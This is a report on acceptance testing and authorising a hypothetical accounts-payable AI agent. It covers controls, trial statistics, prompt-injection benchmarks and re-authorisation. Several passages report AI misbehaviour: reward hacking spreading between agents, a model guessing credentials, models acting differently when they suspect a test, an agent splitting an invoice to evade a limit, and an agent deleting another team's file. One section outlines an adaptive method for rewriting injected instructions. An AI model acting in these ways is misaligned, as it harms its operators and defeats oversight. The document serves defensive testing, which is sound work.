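A check of the permission set shows the manufacturer which combinations need a control. To refuse a dangerous agent, or withhold payment for it, the manufacturer also needs acceptance criteria about the agent as it will run. A weak contract might contain only this clause:

> Each connector passes its security review.

The payables agent would have met it on launch day. The integrator could even satisfy it before connecting the tools, because the clause doesn't cover what the agent does with them. A testable clause names the outcome, the test and the result that counts as failure:

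> Tool C rejects every change to a supplier's bank account unless a clerk has recorded a call to the phone number already on file. A reviewer sends tool C 200 requests without a valid record, using the agent's own credential. If tool C accepts any of them, the agent fails acceptance.

Two people who ran this test separately should reach the same verdict. It covers only one danger, so the manufacturer needs several such clauses.

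### Where the criteria come from

Published guidance supplies some of these criteria. FINOS recommends a record that links every requirement to its test cases and results, and retesting after the team fixes a serious fault. Amazon Web Services' *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* describes four levels of testing. The last is shadow testing, in which the agent works on real traffic alongside the live process. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) argue that a model needs new tests inside the workflow where it will run, because some risks remain after its developer has tested it alone.

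The proposals in the table's last column come from the payables example, not from a published standard, though some standards may contain similar requirements.

| Criterion | Published support | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen configuration | FINOS: a test environment close to the live one; AWS: version records for prompts and test data | A list of every permission and fallback model, compared with the live systems |
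| Forbidden outcomes | Feng and colleagues: a programmed check for each test | A test of the check itself |
| Broken unsafe sets | Research on controls outside the model | A tested control for every minimal unsafe set |
| End-to-end trials | FINOS, AWS, Ghosh and colleagues | Sample sizes and failure thresholds |
| Loss cap | None cited | The whole criterion |
| Stop and credential withdrawal | AWS: rehearsed return to an earlier version | A timed drill that retries every credential |
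| Logs | Ghosh and colleagues: a full trace of each run | Reconstruction by someone who did not see the run |

### Recording the accepted configuration

The integrator should record exactly what the company is accepting: the model's version, its instructions, the tools and their descriptions, the permissions of each credential, the data sources, the memory settings and the human checks. The owners of the mailbox, supplier database and payment system then export the agent's actual permissions and compare them with the record. Design documents alone aren't enough, as Anthropic found when test machines it had believed were offline turned out not to be.

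Naming one model may not be enough either. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, explains that a safety filter can block a request and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one test of coding agents, Opus 4.8 handled about 64 per cent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. An accounts department would probably trigger the filter much less often, but the record should still name both models.

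The agent fails this criterion if the record differs in any way from the running system, because the test results would then apply to a different agent.

### Writing outcomes that software can check

The managers' second forbidden outcome was money going to a fraudster. A tester cannot check for this directly because no field in a payment system identifies fraudsters. Feng and colleagues give each test a goal, a starting state and a small program that checks whether the harm occurred by inspecting the tool calls and the system's final state, rather than relying on the model's account of what it did.

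The manufacturer could rewrite its outcomes in the same spirit:

- Money leaves for an account that no clerk has confirmed with the supplier.
- Contract terms reach someone outside the company who is not a party to that contract.
- Payments on one purchase order pass $10,000 in total without approval from the finance staff.

The last one is new, and covers the agent that asks a supplier to split a $14,000 invoice.

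Leaks are the hardest of the three to detect, because an agent can paraphrase. A tester can put an unusual figure in each test contract, such as a discount of 7.31 per cent, and search outgoing emails for it. A person should also read a sample of the emails, since the search would miss a phrase like "a little over seven per cent".

The managers are responsible for this list, and a tester writes programs to detect each outcome on it. The tester then deliberately causes each outcome by calling the tools directly in a test copy of the system. If a program fails to report an outcome the tester caused, the agent cannot pass, because a clean result from that program wouldn't show that the agent had avoided the outcome.

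### Breaking the unsafe sets outside the model

The new wording changes the minimal unsafe sets. The agent could mistype an account number without a fraudster being involved, so tools C and D are now enough for a payment to an unconfirmed account. Tool D alone can break the purchase-order rule. The reviewers should therefore list the minimal unsafe sets for each outcome and match each set to a control.

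| Outcome | Minimal unsafe sets | Control | Requests the control must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to an unconfirmed account | {C, D} | Tool C requires a clerk's record of a phone call | No record; a record for another supplier or account; a record already used |
| Leak of contract terms | {A, E}, {B, E} | Software opens each session for one supplier. A and B return only that supplier's files, and E writes only to staff and that supplier's contacts on file | Another supplier's file; an address not on file |
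| Purchase order over the limit | {D} | Tool D adds up the payments on each order | An invoice that takes the total above $10,000; an invoice with no order number |

The integrator builds these controls, and a reviewer who didn't build them chooses the test requests. The reviewer sends the requests straight to the tools with the agent's credential. If they went through the model instead, the model might not send them, and the test wouldn't show whether the controls worked. The reviewer also checks that the agent's credential can't create a clerk's record, and that the agent's memory doesn't carry one supplier's information into another supplier's session.

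The agent fails if even one forbidden request is accepted, or if any control exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions, such as "never change bank details without confirmation".

Some risk remains even if every control works. A fraudster who has taken over a supplier's mailbox could still get that supplier's own contract terms, and a clerk could log a call that never took place.

### Running the whole agent

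The reviewers can only write controls for dangers they have thought of. End-to-end trials may reveal others. Testers should give the agent credentials with the same permissions as the live ones, but connect it to mailboxes the company owns, a bank's test service and copies of the supplier records. Before the first trial, a tester should confirm that the agent cannot reach a real supplier or bank.

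The trials need to include ordinary work as well as attacks, because an agent that ignored every email would resist every attack but make no payments. Feng and colleagues make a harmless version of each attack case, with the same task but no hostile content.

For the attacks, crude planted instructions are a poor test, because current models ignore many of them. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, describe a way to search for better ones:

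1. The tester plants a simple instruction and records which tools the agent calls, and in what order.
2. A program rewrites the instruction so that it looks like a necessary step in the user's task.
3. The tester runs the agent again. If the new wording produces a sequence of calls that nobody has seen before, the program keeps it for further rewriting, even if the attack failed.
4. The cycle continues until the tester runs out of time or budget.

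A crude email might ask the payables agent for a competitor's contract, while a rewritten one might say that the agent must send the contract for comparison before the invoice can be matched. On AgentDojo, with the older model GPT-4.1, this method was 33 per cent more effective at finding weaknesses than a search that ignored the tool calls. It also found working variants of nine out of ten malicious skills for OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6.

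The agent fails the trial if it produces a forbidden outcome. The testers should also count the requests that a control blocked. If tool C blocked 40 changes of bank details, the agent may still pass, but the company would know how heavily it relies on tool C to stop them.

Finally, the company can run the agent on the real inbox for two weeks in a shadow test, in which tools C, D and E record its requests without carrying them out. This exposes the agent to emails that no tester would invent. The company learns less about long jobs, because the agent never sees the real result of a payment or the reply to an email.

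### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the agent makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of its jobs. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* are free of serious errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. Any higher error rate would produce such a result less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

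| Clean trials | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors in a month of 2,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Up to 200 |
| 300 | About 1% | Up to 20 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | Up to 2 |
| 6,000 | About 0.05% | Up to 1 |

The last column shows monthly averages, and the true rate could be far below the bound. Still, a supplier who reports 300 perfect trials has not ruled out 20 wrong payments a month. The manufacturer could test the agent on 3,000 past invoices, about six weeks' worth.

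If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly three errors a month after 3,000 trials. The integrator should then fix the fault and start the count again. It must also report every attempt. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. But an integrator who repeated those 3,000 trials ten times would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one clean result to show the buyer.

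The trials must also resemble the agent's future work, and their results must be independent of each other. Running 30 invoices 100 times each gives 3,000 trials, but if the outcome depends mostly on the invoice, the bound is closer to 10 per cent than to 0.1 per cent. A random sample of past invoices avoids this problem, though it may contain few of the rare cases that component tests can cover.

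The lower pass rates that FINOS allows are reasonable for less serious mistakes, such as a wrong expense code or an invoice that the agent needlessly passes to a clerk. The manufacturer might allow 60 such errors in 3,000 trials, but no wrong payments or forbidden outcomes.

### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* bound applies to cases drawn at random, but an attacker chooses the case. If two of 1,000 possible wordings of a fraudulent email fool the agent, a tester who tries 300 of them at random will miss both about half the time. The tester's 1 per cent bound would then be correct, since only 0.2 per cent of the wordings work, but a fraudster who found one of those two could use it repeatedly.

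Willison (2026) made this point about a case in which 6,000 attempted attacks failed. The 3/*n* rule would put the success rate below 0.05 per cent. Willison agreed that training seems to make attacks much harder, but wrote that the result "provides no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach. He still advises against deploying an agent where prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

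Even an attacker with little skill can keep trying, so the next table gives published success rates for one attempt and for several. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Fable 5.1 from Anthropic.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
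| Opus 4.6, restricted coding tasks | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Fable 5.1, newer set of attacks | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 |

A buyer can't calculate the last column from the middle one. If each attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99 per cent of the time, well above the reported 63 per cent. Attacks probably fail almost every time in some situations and succeed within a few attempts in others. So the buyer needs both figures and the number of different situations in which at least one attack succeeded.

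### What published injection rates can tell a buyer

The Fable 5.1 figures in the table come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models, across 37 scenarios such as stealing private data or making an unintended payment. It grew out of public competitions in which people tried to hijack agents by planting instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, describe one of these competitions.

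Fable 5.1 did much better on this test than its competitors. Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2 per cent of the time, and for most others the rate was between 24 and 53 per cent. When Fable 5.1 used tools, as the payables agent does, no attack succeeded. A buyer choosing between models could reasonably give weight to these results.

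The same system card reports a much worse result. Gray Swan also built an automated attacker that learns from experience, trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. The strongest version succeeded in 56.87 per cent of its attempts and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's additional filters for planted instructions, it succeeded in 12.8 per cent of attempts, but still at least once in 36 scenarios.

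All of those successes without the filters came through the fallback model, Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is good evidence that the newer model resists these attacks, but a customer's agent would get answers from both models. Anthropic considers the test a stress test rather than a forecast, because real attackers seldom know the system they are attacking, and they risk detection with each attempt. That objection is fair for most targets, but a supplier inbox gives attackers more chances than most, since anyone may write to it and nobody expects every email to be perfect.

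Published attack success rates also change when the test changes. In July, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time on Gray Swan's test. By September, the model's rate was 4.8 per cent. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, and Gray Swan began testing with the fallback models switched on.

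An attack success rate of zero can be misleading too. With all of Anthropic's safeguards on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack succeeds would be about 2.7 per cent. But the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well the safeguards would block attacks designed to defeat them.

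Other developers have published less. VentureBeat found in a spring 2026 comparison that Anthropic had reported prompt injection results for four kinds of agent work. OpenAI had reported them for one, with a single score against known attacks, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's newer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on prompt injection.

The manufacturer can use a published rate to choose a model and to decide how many attempts its own testers should make. It could also rule out any model whose developer doesn't report repeated attempts. But the rate cannot satisfy an acceptance criterion for the payables agent, because none of these tests included the company's tools, permissions or clerks. The tests also count hidden instructions, and a fraudster's polite request to change bank details may contain none. For such requests, a more worrying result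 in the Fable 5.1 system card is that the underlying model accepts claims of authority it cannot verify more readily than Opus 5 does.

The figures also go out of date quickly. On 9 November, about two months after releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced it with the model described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### When a model recognises a test

All these trials rely on the agent behaving at work as it did in the test. A model that notices signs of a test might be more careful than usual, which would make it look safer than it is. Conversely, in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the models did harm partly because they were inclined to believe that real systems were simulated.

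Anthropic checks its models' internal activity, as well as their written reasoning, for signs that they think they are being tested. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), reports the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Anthropic's reviewing system judged that in 43 per cent of the audit records the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, so a reader can't tell whether to trust the other safety results more or less.

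The 43 per cent comes from Anthropic's audit scenarios, and sorting invoices may look much less like a test. If the same share applied to the manufacturer's 3,000 trials, and the company disregarded every trial that the model recognised as a test, the remaining 1,710 would give an upper bound of about 3.5 errors a month instead of 2. If the model recognised all 3,000, the trials would provide very little evidence about its behaviour at work.

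The company can make the model less likely to recognise a test by using realistic supplier names, amounts and email histories, avoiding labels such as "Test Supplier Ltd", and scattering the planted emails among ordinary ones. Testers can also measure how much recognising a test changes the agent's behaviour by running 100 cases twice, once in realistic form and once with obvious signs of a test. If the agent behaves differently in the two versions, its good results deserve less trust. Identical behaviour is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

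Controls outside the model are a better answer. Tool C rejects an unconfirmed account whether or not the model classifies the situation as a test, so the evidence for that control holds either way.

### Capping the loss

A limit of $10,000 per payment doesn't limit the total. Twenty fraudulent payments could cost $200,000, and the company might not notice until the real suppliers complained weeks later. A daily cap on all payments wouldn't help much, because it would have to be high enough for ordinary business.

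A narrower cap works better against the fraud. Tool D could allow no more than $20,000 in total to recently changed accounts until a clerk has confirmed that the suppliers received the money. It would refuse any payment that exceeded this limit and alert the finance staff. Even if a fraudster deceived both the agent and the clerk who approved the change, the company would lose at most $20,000 by this route before someone spoke to a supplier again. The finance department should choose the figure, since it knows what the company can afford to lose and how many extra calls its clerks can make.

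Spending even one dollar over the cap is a failure. The integrator tests this with payments just below the cap, at the cap and above it. The integrator should also send two payments at the same moment, because a badly written tool might check the total for both before adding either payment to it.

A leak has no obvious dollar limit, so the company can instead limit how many suppliers' files the agent opens. At about 100 invoices a day, a limit of 40 files an hour would leave plenty of room for normal work and stop an agent that was going through the whole archive.

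### Stopping the agent

Stopping the model's loop may not stop everything the agent has started. Payments may still be queued, and some systems accept an access token until it expires, even after an administrator has disabled the account. AWS warns that teams that have never rehearsed a rollback discover missing permissions and mismatched versions during a real incident. Revoking credentials can also go wrong, as it did at Cline.

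The manufacturer should therefore hold a drill without warning the staff on duty. While several test payments are queued, the employee responsible at that hour stops the agent. The owners of the mailbox, supplier database and payment system then withdraw its credentials. A tester notes the time of the agent's last successful action and tries every withdrawn credential on every tool. The company also checks that clerks receive a list of unfinished jobs.

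The tester should look for spare credentials in places the agent can read, such as shared folders and old emails. While training the model behind Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that some exercises had accidentally rewarded it for guessing credentials, and that it had started doing so in other exercises too. The agent fails the drill if any payment goes out, or any old credential still works, more than five minutes after the order to stop.

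### Reconstructing a sequence of calls

Each tool in the payables agent keeps its own log. Tool C's log shows the old and new bank details, and tool D's shows the payment, but neither shows which email the agent had read beforehand. An investigator needs one record that joins the logs.

Ghosh and colleagues recorded 10,796 complete runs of a research agent, with the inputs, outputs and intermediate tool calls of each run in a single file. The manufacturer's record should also include the credential used for each call, the clerk's approvals and the model that answered, including any fallback. Software outside the agent should write the record where the agent cannot change it. Since the record will contain contract terms, few people should be able to read it.

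The company can test the logs by giving 20 of them to an employee who did not see the runs. Five of the logs come from runs in which a planted email influenced the agent. Using only the logs, the employee lists every call in order and identifies what the agent had read before each one. A tester compares this list with a separate recording made during the runs. The logs fail if the list misses a call, puts calls in the wrong order or leaves an email unidentified.

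The logs can't prove why the model made a call. The model's written reasoning may explain it, but the model behind Fable 5.1 can control what it writes there more reliably than almost all of its predecessors. The calls and their results are therefore firmer evidence than the reasoning.

### An acceptance schedule for the accounts-payable agent

This schedule covers one agent that has tools A to E and handles about 2,000 invoices a month. The figures are proposals for the imaginary manufacturer, and another company should set its own. The agent must meet every criterion, however well it scores on the others.

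| Criterion | Evidence | Who produces it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Frozen configuration | Record of models and fallbacks, instructions, tools, permissions, data, memory, safeguards and human checks; permission lists from the live systems | Integrator writes the record; system owners export the lists | Any difference between the record and the running agent |
| 2. Forbidden outcomes | Three written outcomes, a program that detects each one, and a forced example of each | Managers write the outcomes; a tester writes and tries the programs | A program misses its forced example |
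| 3. Broken unsafe sets | Controls for {C, D}, {A, E}, {B, E} and {D}; 200 invalid requests to each control | Integrator builds the controls; an independent reviewer sends the requests | One accepted request, or a control that exists only in the model's instructions |
| 4a. Ordinary work | 3,000 past invoices chosen at random; 100 paired cases for test recognition; results of every attempt | Company's test team | One wrong payment or forbidden outcome; more than 60 minor errors; an unexplained difference between the pairs |
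| 4b. Hostile content | 20 scenarios with 200 adaptive attempts each; results by attempt and by scenario | Testers independent of the integrator | One forbidden outcome |
| 5. Loss cap | Payments around the $20,000 cap on changed accounts, including simultaneous ones; an attempt to open more than 40 supplier files in an hour | Finance sets the limits; integrator tests them | Any payment or file beyond a limit |
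| 6. Stop and withdrawal | Unannounced drill with queued payments; every old credential retried on every tool | Employee on duty, system owners and a tester | Any action, or any working credential, after five minutes |
| 7. Logs | 20 runs reconstructed from the logs alone | Employee who did not see the runs | A missing call, a wrong order or an unidentified source |

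## Who signs for the whole agent, and when must it be accepted again?

The acceptance schedule lists who produces each piece of evidence, but not who decides whether the agent may go live. When the manufacturer first launched the agent, the heads of finance and purchasing approved access to their own systems, a security reviewer approved each connector, and the project manager accepted the integrator's work.

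All of these approvals could be correct. If the agent later pays a fraudster, the head of finance can show that tool D stayed within its limit, and the head of purchasing can show that tool C changed the right record. But nobody approved giving one agent A, C and D together, so nobody is accountable for the combination. Even if the contracts determine who pays for the loss, they leave open who was entitled to take the risk.

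Investigators may also struggle to trace the decision. The Australian Signals Directorate describes several agents, each with a narrow job, that jointly approve payments. When a payment goes wrong, the logs are scattered and no single step explains the error.

One person with authority over every system involved has to decide whether this agent may hold all these permissions together. More signatures wouldn't help if each signer assumed that someone else had examined the combination. The head of finance can accept a risk of fraud but can't accept the risk of leaked contract terms on behalf of purchasing. At the manufacturer, the right person is probably the chief operating officer, who manages both departments. The project manager would be a poor choice, because a refusal would delay the manager's own project.

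### One authorisation for the whole deployment

*AI Agents in Action*, which the World Economic Forum wrote with the consultancy Capgemini and released in May 2026, includes a form for such a decision. The form, called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), records what an agent may do in one workflow, so a company that uses the same agent in two workflows needs two profiles. Agents that work together share one profile, which covers their combined tools and authority.

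The profile has seven sections, which the manufacturer might fill in like this:

| Section | Possible entry for the payables agent |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Handles suppliers' invoices and questions; may not negotiate prices |
| B. Operating context | The inbox, contracts, supplier records, payment system and outgoing email |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Pays up to $10,000; changes bank details only after a clerk's phone call |
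| D. Controls and enforcement | Tool C refuses any change without a record of the call |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Trial results, and the further results needed before the payment limit rises |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | One joined log of tool calls; every change to the model, tools or permissions |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Names, dates, the next review and the changes that require a new decision |

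Two people have to approve the draft. The deployment owner answers for the agent's results, and the accountable risk owner approves its initial authority and any later increase. For the manufacturer, these could be the head of accounts payable and the chief operating officer. A third person, the operations owner, supervises the live agent and can intervene. The company should decide in advance who settles disputes between the operations owner and the risk owner.

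The project must also pass phase gates, points at which it stops until it meets stated conditions. Before the integrator starts building the controls, there must be one planned for every limit on the agent's authority. Before launch, the integrator must show that nobody can bypass those controls in normal operation, and the trial results must meet the agreed thresholds and identify the exact configuration tested. After launch, the owners review the agent on a schedule and authorise it again after an incident or any change to its scope, tools or authority.

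The rule for a new model is less clear. The World Economic Forum lists changing the model among possible improvements, and requires a new authorisation if an improvement affects the agent's "practical mandate". But a new model can leave every permission unchanged, so a busy team could decide that the mandate hasn't changed and skip the review. The manufacturer should name model changes in section G.

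The profile is a sensible design, but there is little evidence yet that it prevents harm. The World Economic Forum drew on workshops and interviews, and calls the profile an early contribution to a future standard. The Forum does not compare companies that used the profile with companies that didn't.

It also concedes that authorising the whole deployment may not be enough, and that companies may need to authorise components too as tasks spread across changing combinations of tools and agents. For example, if an agent chooses tools from a large catalogue during each job, nobody can sign for a fixed set beforehand, so the company would have to approve limits for each tool and a rule for combining them. Component approvals alone would still be inadequate because, as the World Economic Forum warns, a group of perfectly certified agents can break a policy together.

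Under its own rule for combining agents, when one agent calls another, the second may use only the permissions that both hold. This stops an agent from using another's permissions to do what it couldn't do itself, but applied literally, it would also block the manufacturer's two-agent design. The intake agent holds tools A and E and the payment agent holds B and D. Because they share no permissions, the payment agent could never pay an invoice that the intake agent sent it. The company would need to treat the form passed between them as data that the payment agent checks under its own authority, rather than as a command.

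### The US federal authorisation to operate

US federal agencies have long approved each computer system as a whole. Under the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a senior official must grant a system an authorisation to operate before an agency puts it into use. The official receives a security plan, an assessment of whether the controls work, and a list of known weaknesses with a plan for fixing them. Staff can prepare the decision, but the official can't delegate it.

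By signing, the official accepts the risk that remains after the controls, but doesn't declare the system safe. The official can refuse to sign if that risk is too high. The manufacturer's chief operating officer could sign a similar statement, accepting that a fraudster who deceived both the agent and a clerk might take up to $20,000 before the loss cap stopped further payments.

The officer who signs for the agent must be free to refuse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the payables agent shouldn't go live, because it changes bank details and sends money. An officer who signs anyway should write down why the controls justify an exception.

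The federal procedure can miss risks from agents because each authorisation covers only the components inside a stated boundary and leaves out connected systems that have their own authorisation. This works well for a payroll system that sends a bank the same kind of file every month. But suppose an agent uses an agency's email, contract and payment systems, each with its own authorisation. If the agency draws the agent's boundary around the model and its connecting software, the official might never consider what the agent can do across the three systems. The boundary should at least include every credential the agent holds, even when the system that accepts the credential is outside it.

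### Where does the agent end?

The boundary is harder to draw when an agent uses other organisations' services. The payables agent's model may run on the model developer's computers, the agent's payments pass through a bank, and its emails could reach a supplier's agent.

The World Economic Forum divides deployments into three levels. At the first, agents work inside one organisation. At the second, several organisations share a platform and its rules. At the third, agents work across organisations and platforms, and no central authority controls them. At this third level, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may have different spending limits or approval rules, and the Forum offers no general way to resolve the conflict.

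The manufacturer could draw its boundary around everything it can configure or switch off, including the tools, credentials, instructions and human checks. It would still treat messages from outside as untrusted, even those from a supplier's verified agent. For each connection across the boundary, it would record what may leave, what may enter and how to cut the connection. The model is hard to place on either side because it makes the agent's decisions but its developer controls it. The manufacturer therefore has to record the model's version and require notice of changes.

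NIST is working on part of this problem. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argues for a strong identity foundation for agents, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continues a NIST series on agents' identity, authentication and authorisation. If each agent has its own identity, a bank can distinguish the payables agent from a clerk, and the company can withdraw one agent's access without affecting the others, but verifying the agent's identity would not stop it from paying a fraudster.

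In October, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of an agent system can include several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them, which supports drawing one boundary around the group.

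One of the practices is to verify and strengthen containment after an incident, before the agent resumes work. The manufacturer could adopt this, but would need a wider definition of an incident. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which the agent took significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker had directed. That might include splitting an invoice to avoid a limit, but not obeying a fraudster's email, because an attacker directed that action. The agent should have to be accepted again after either event.

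### How an acceptance expires

The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, announced on 1 May by the US cyber security agency CISA (2026), includes a scenario that shows how an approval can become outdated. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents begin to rely on its work. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool connected to the agent and gains all the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made every request.

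The scenario is invented. The agent in it had too much access from the start, so a good launch review could have reduced the damage. But that review would have taken place before the attacker controlled the tool and before others depended on the agent.

The payables agent could become unsafe in a similar way. Suppose the company adds tool F, which fetches exchange rates from an outside service. F can't read contracts, change records or send money, so a reviewer might approve it in minutes. But an attacker who controlled the service could use its replies for prompt injection, so F could replace the supplier inbox in both of the original unsafe sets.

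Under the reviewers' original rules, adding F creates two more minimal unsafe sets, {B, E, F} and {C, D, F}, alongside the existing {A, B, E} and {A, C, D}. The total number of unsafe sets rises from 7 out of 31 to 21 out of 63. If the company had made the agent safe by removing tool A, adding F would bring back both dangers.

### Which changes need a new acceptance?

A full repeat covers every criterion in the acceptance schedule, and a partial repeat covers only those that the change could affect. This division is a proposal for the manufacturer:

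| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool that changes records, moves money or sends data out | A new forbidden outcome becomes possible | Everything |
| New tool that only reads | It brings in hostile instructions or private data | Permission-set check, invalid requests, hostile content sent through the tool, a sample of ordinary work |
| Credential with wider permissions | An existing tool can do something new | Everything |
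| Replacement credential with the same permissions | The old credential still works | Comparison of permissions; an attempt to use the old credential |
| New data source | Private data reaches the wrong person, or outsiders can plant text | Permission-set check, leak tests and hostile content; everything if outsiders can write to the source |
| New model version or fallback model | The agent uses the same permissions differently | Every trial that involves the model |
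| New tool description | The model chooses the tool at the wrong time | Ordinary and hostile trials of the tasks that might use it |
| Another agent starts relying on this one | The two agents' permissions combine | Everything, with both agents running together |

The configuration record needs updating after every change. According to Spera's model, removing a tool can't make new outcomes reachable, so the company mainly has to check that the agent still does its job. But if software replaces the clerk who phones suppliers, that removes a human check and changes the control on {C, D}, so the company should repeat everything.

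The last row of the table applies even when both agents have already passed alone, because agents can behave differently together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could cheat on a task to pass an automated check, which researchers call reward hacking. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the shared record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the teammates that saw it cheated too.

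Rejecting the cheat offered little protection, as 34 per cent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

These experiments measured cheating on tasks, not payments to fraudsters, so the percentages don't predict what a pair of payables agents would do. The experiments are still good evidence that testing one agent alone may not show how it behaves alongside another. If the manufacturer connects a second agent, its testers should put an example of a forbidden shortcut, such as a split invoice, in the shared record and see whether either agent copies it.

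### What can change with a new model?

Replacing an agent's model can change its behaviour even if its permissions stay the same. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, at the other extreme, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent.

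Versions from one developer differ too. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. Faisal notes that the uncertainty is wide, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5. A buyer can't conclude much from a gap of one or two points, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

Cheating and misusing permissions are different problems. A model might cheat using only the access it needs for the task, by writing a program that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. By contrast, an agent that believes a fraudster's email may misuse tool C while honestly trying to do its job. The two problems can also overlap, as in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, where an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

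Reward Hacking in the Wild's separate collection of 3,607 complaints about agents, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, puts the two problems in different categories. It labels 217 complaints as reward hacking, 237 as unauthorised access and 49 as credential misuse, and a complaint can have more than one label. The complaints are unverified user reports, and a language model assigned the labels, so the counts can't show how common either problem is.

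A model can also do well on one kind of test and worse on another. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 东方财富网, reports that attacks on Gemini 4 Argon in Gray Swan's test of planted instructions succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, one of the best results. Yet the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent of runs. A company that switched to one of them for its resistance to planted instructions might get an agent more likely to take shortcuts.

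The manufacturer should therefore repeat its ordinary and hostile trials when the model changes. It doesn't need to repeat the tests that send invalid requests straight to the tools, because those tests don't involve the model. A company with many agents on the same model has more to retest, since one update can change all of them on the same day.

### Repeated acceptance or enforcement while the agent runs?

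Repeating the full acceptance after every change would be impractical. If the manufacturer's model, tools, credentials and data changed 30 times a year, and each one took two weeks to accept, the company would need 60 weeks of testing a year. Staff would soon postpone security updates or stop reporting changes.

Software can do much of the retesting. Whenever the configuration changes, it can work out what the new set of tools can reach and send the 800 invalid requests in the acceptance schedule, which would take about 13 minutes at one request a second. The 3,000 ordinary trials and 4,000 hostile attempts cost more because they involve the model. At an assumed 50 cents each, they would cost $3,500, less than one fraudulent payment of $10,000. People would still need to read some of the results, rehearse stopping the agent and look for dangers that the existing tests leave out.

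However, a change can trigger a new test only if the company notices the change. In the procurement scenario, the attacker could leave the tool's name, description and version number unchanged. If a tool runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can also alter it without telling anyone. The company therefore needs controls that work between acceptances.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking an agent's identity and permissions at every request, through one central decision point. It warns that a system that checks permissions only at start-up may act on an outdated "allow" decision. In another of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component, and a customer-support agent uses its stored approvals to reach sensitive account functions. Checking permissions at each request could have blocked that access.

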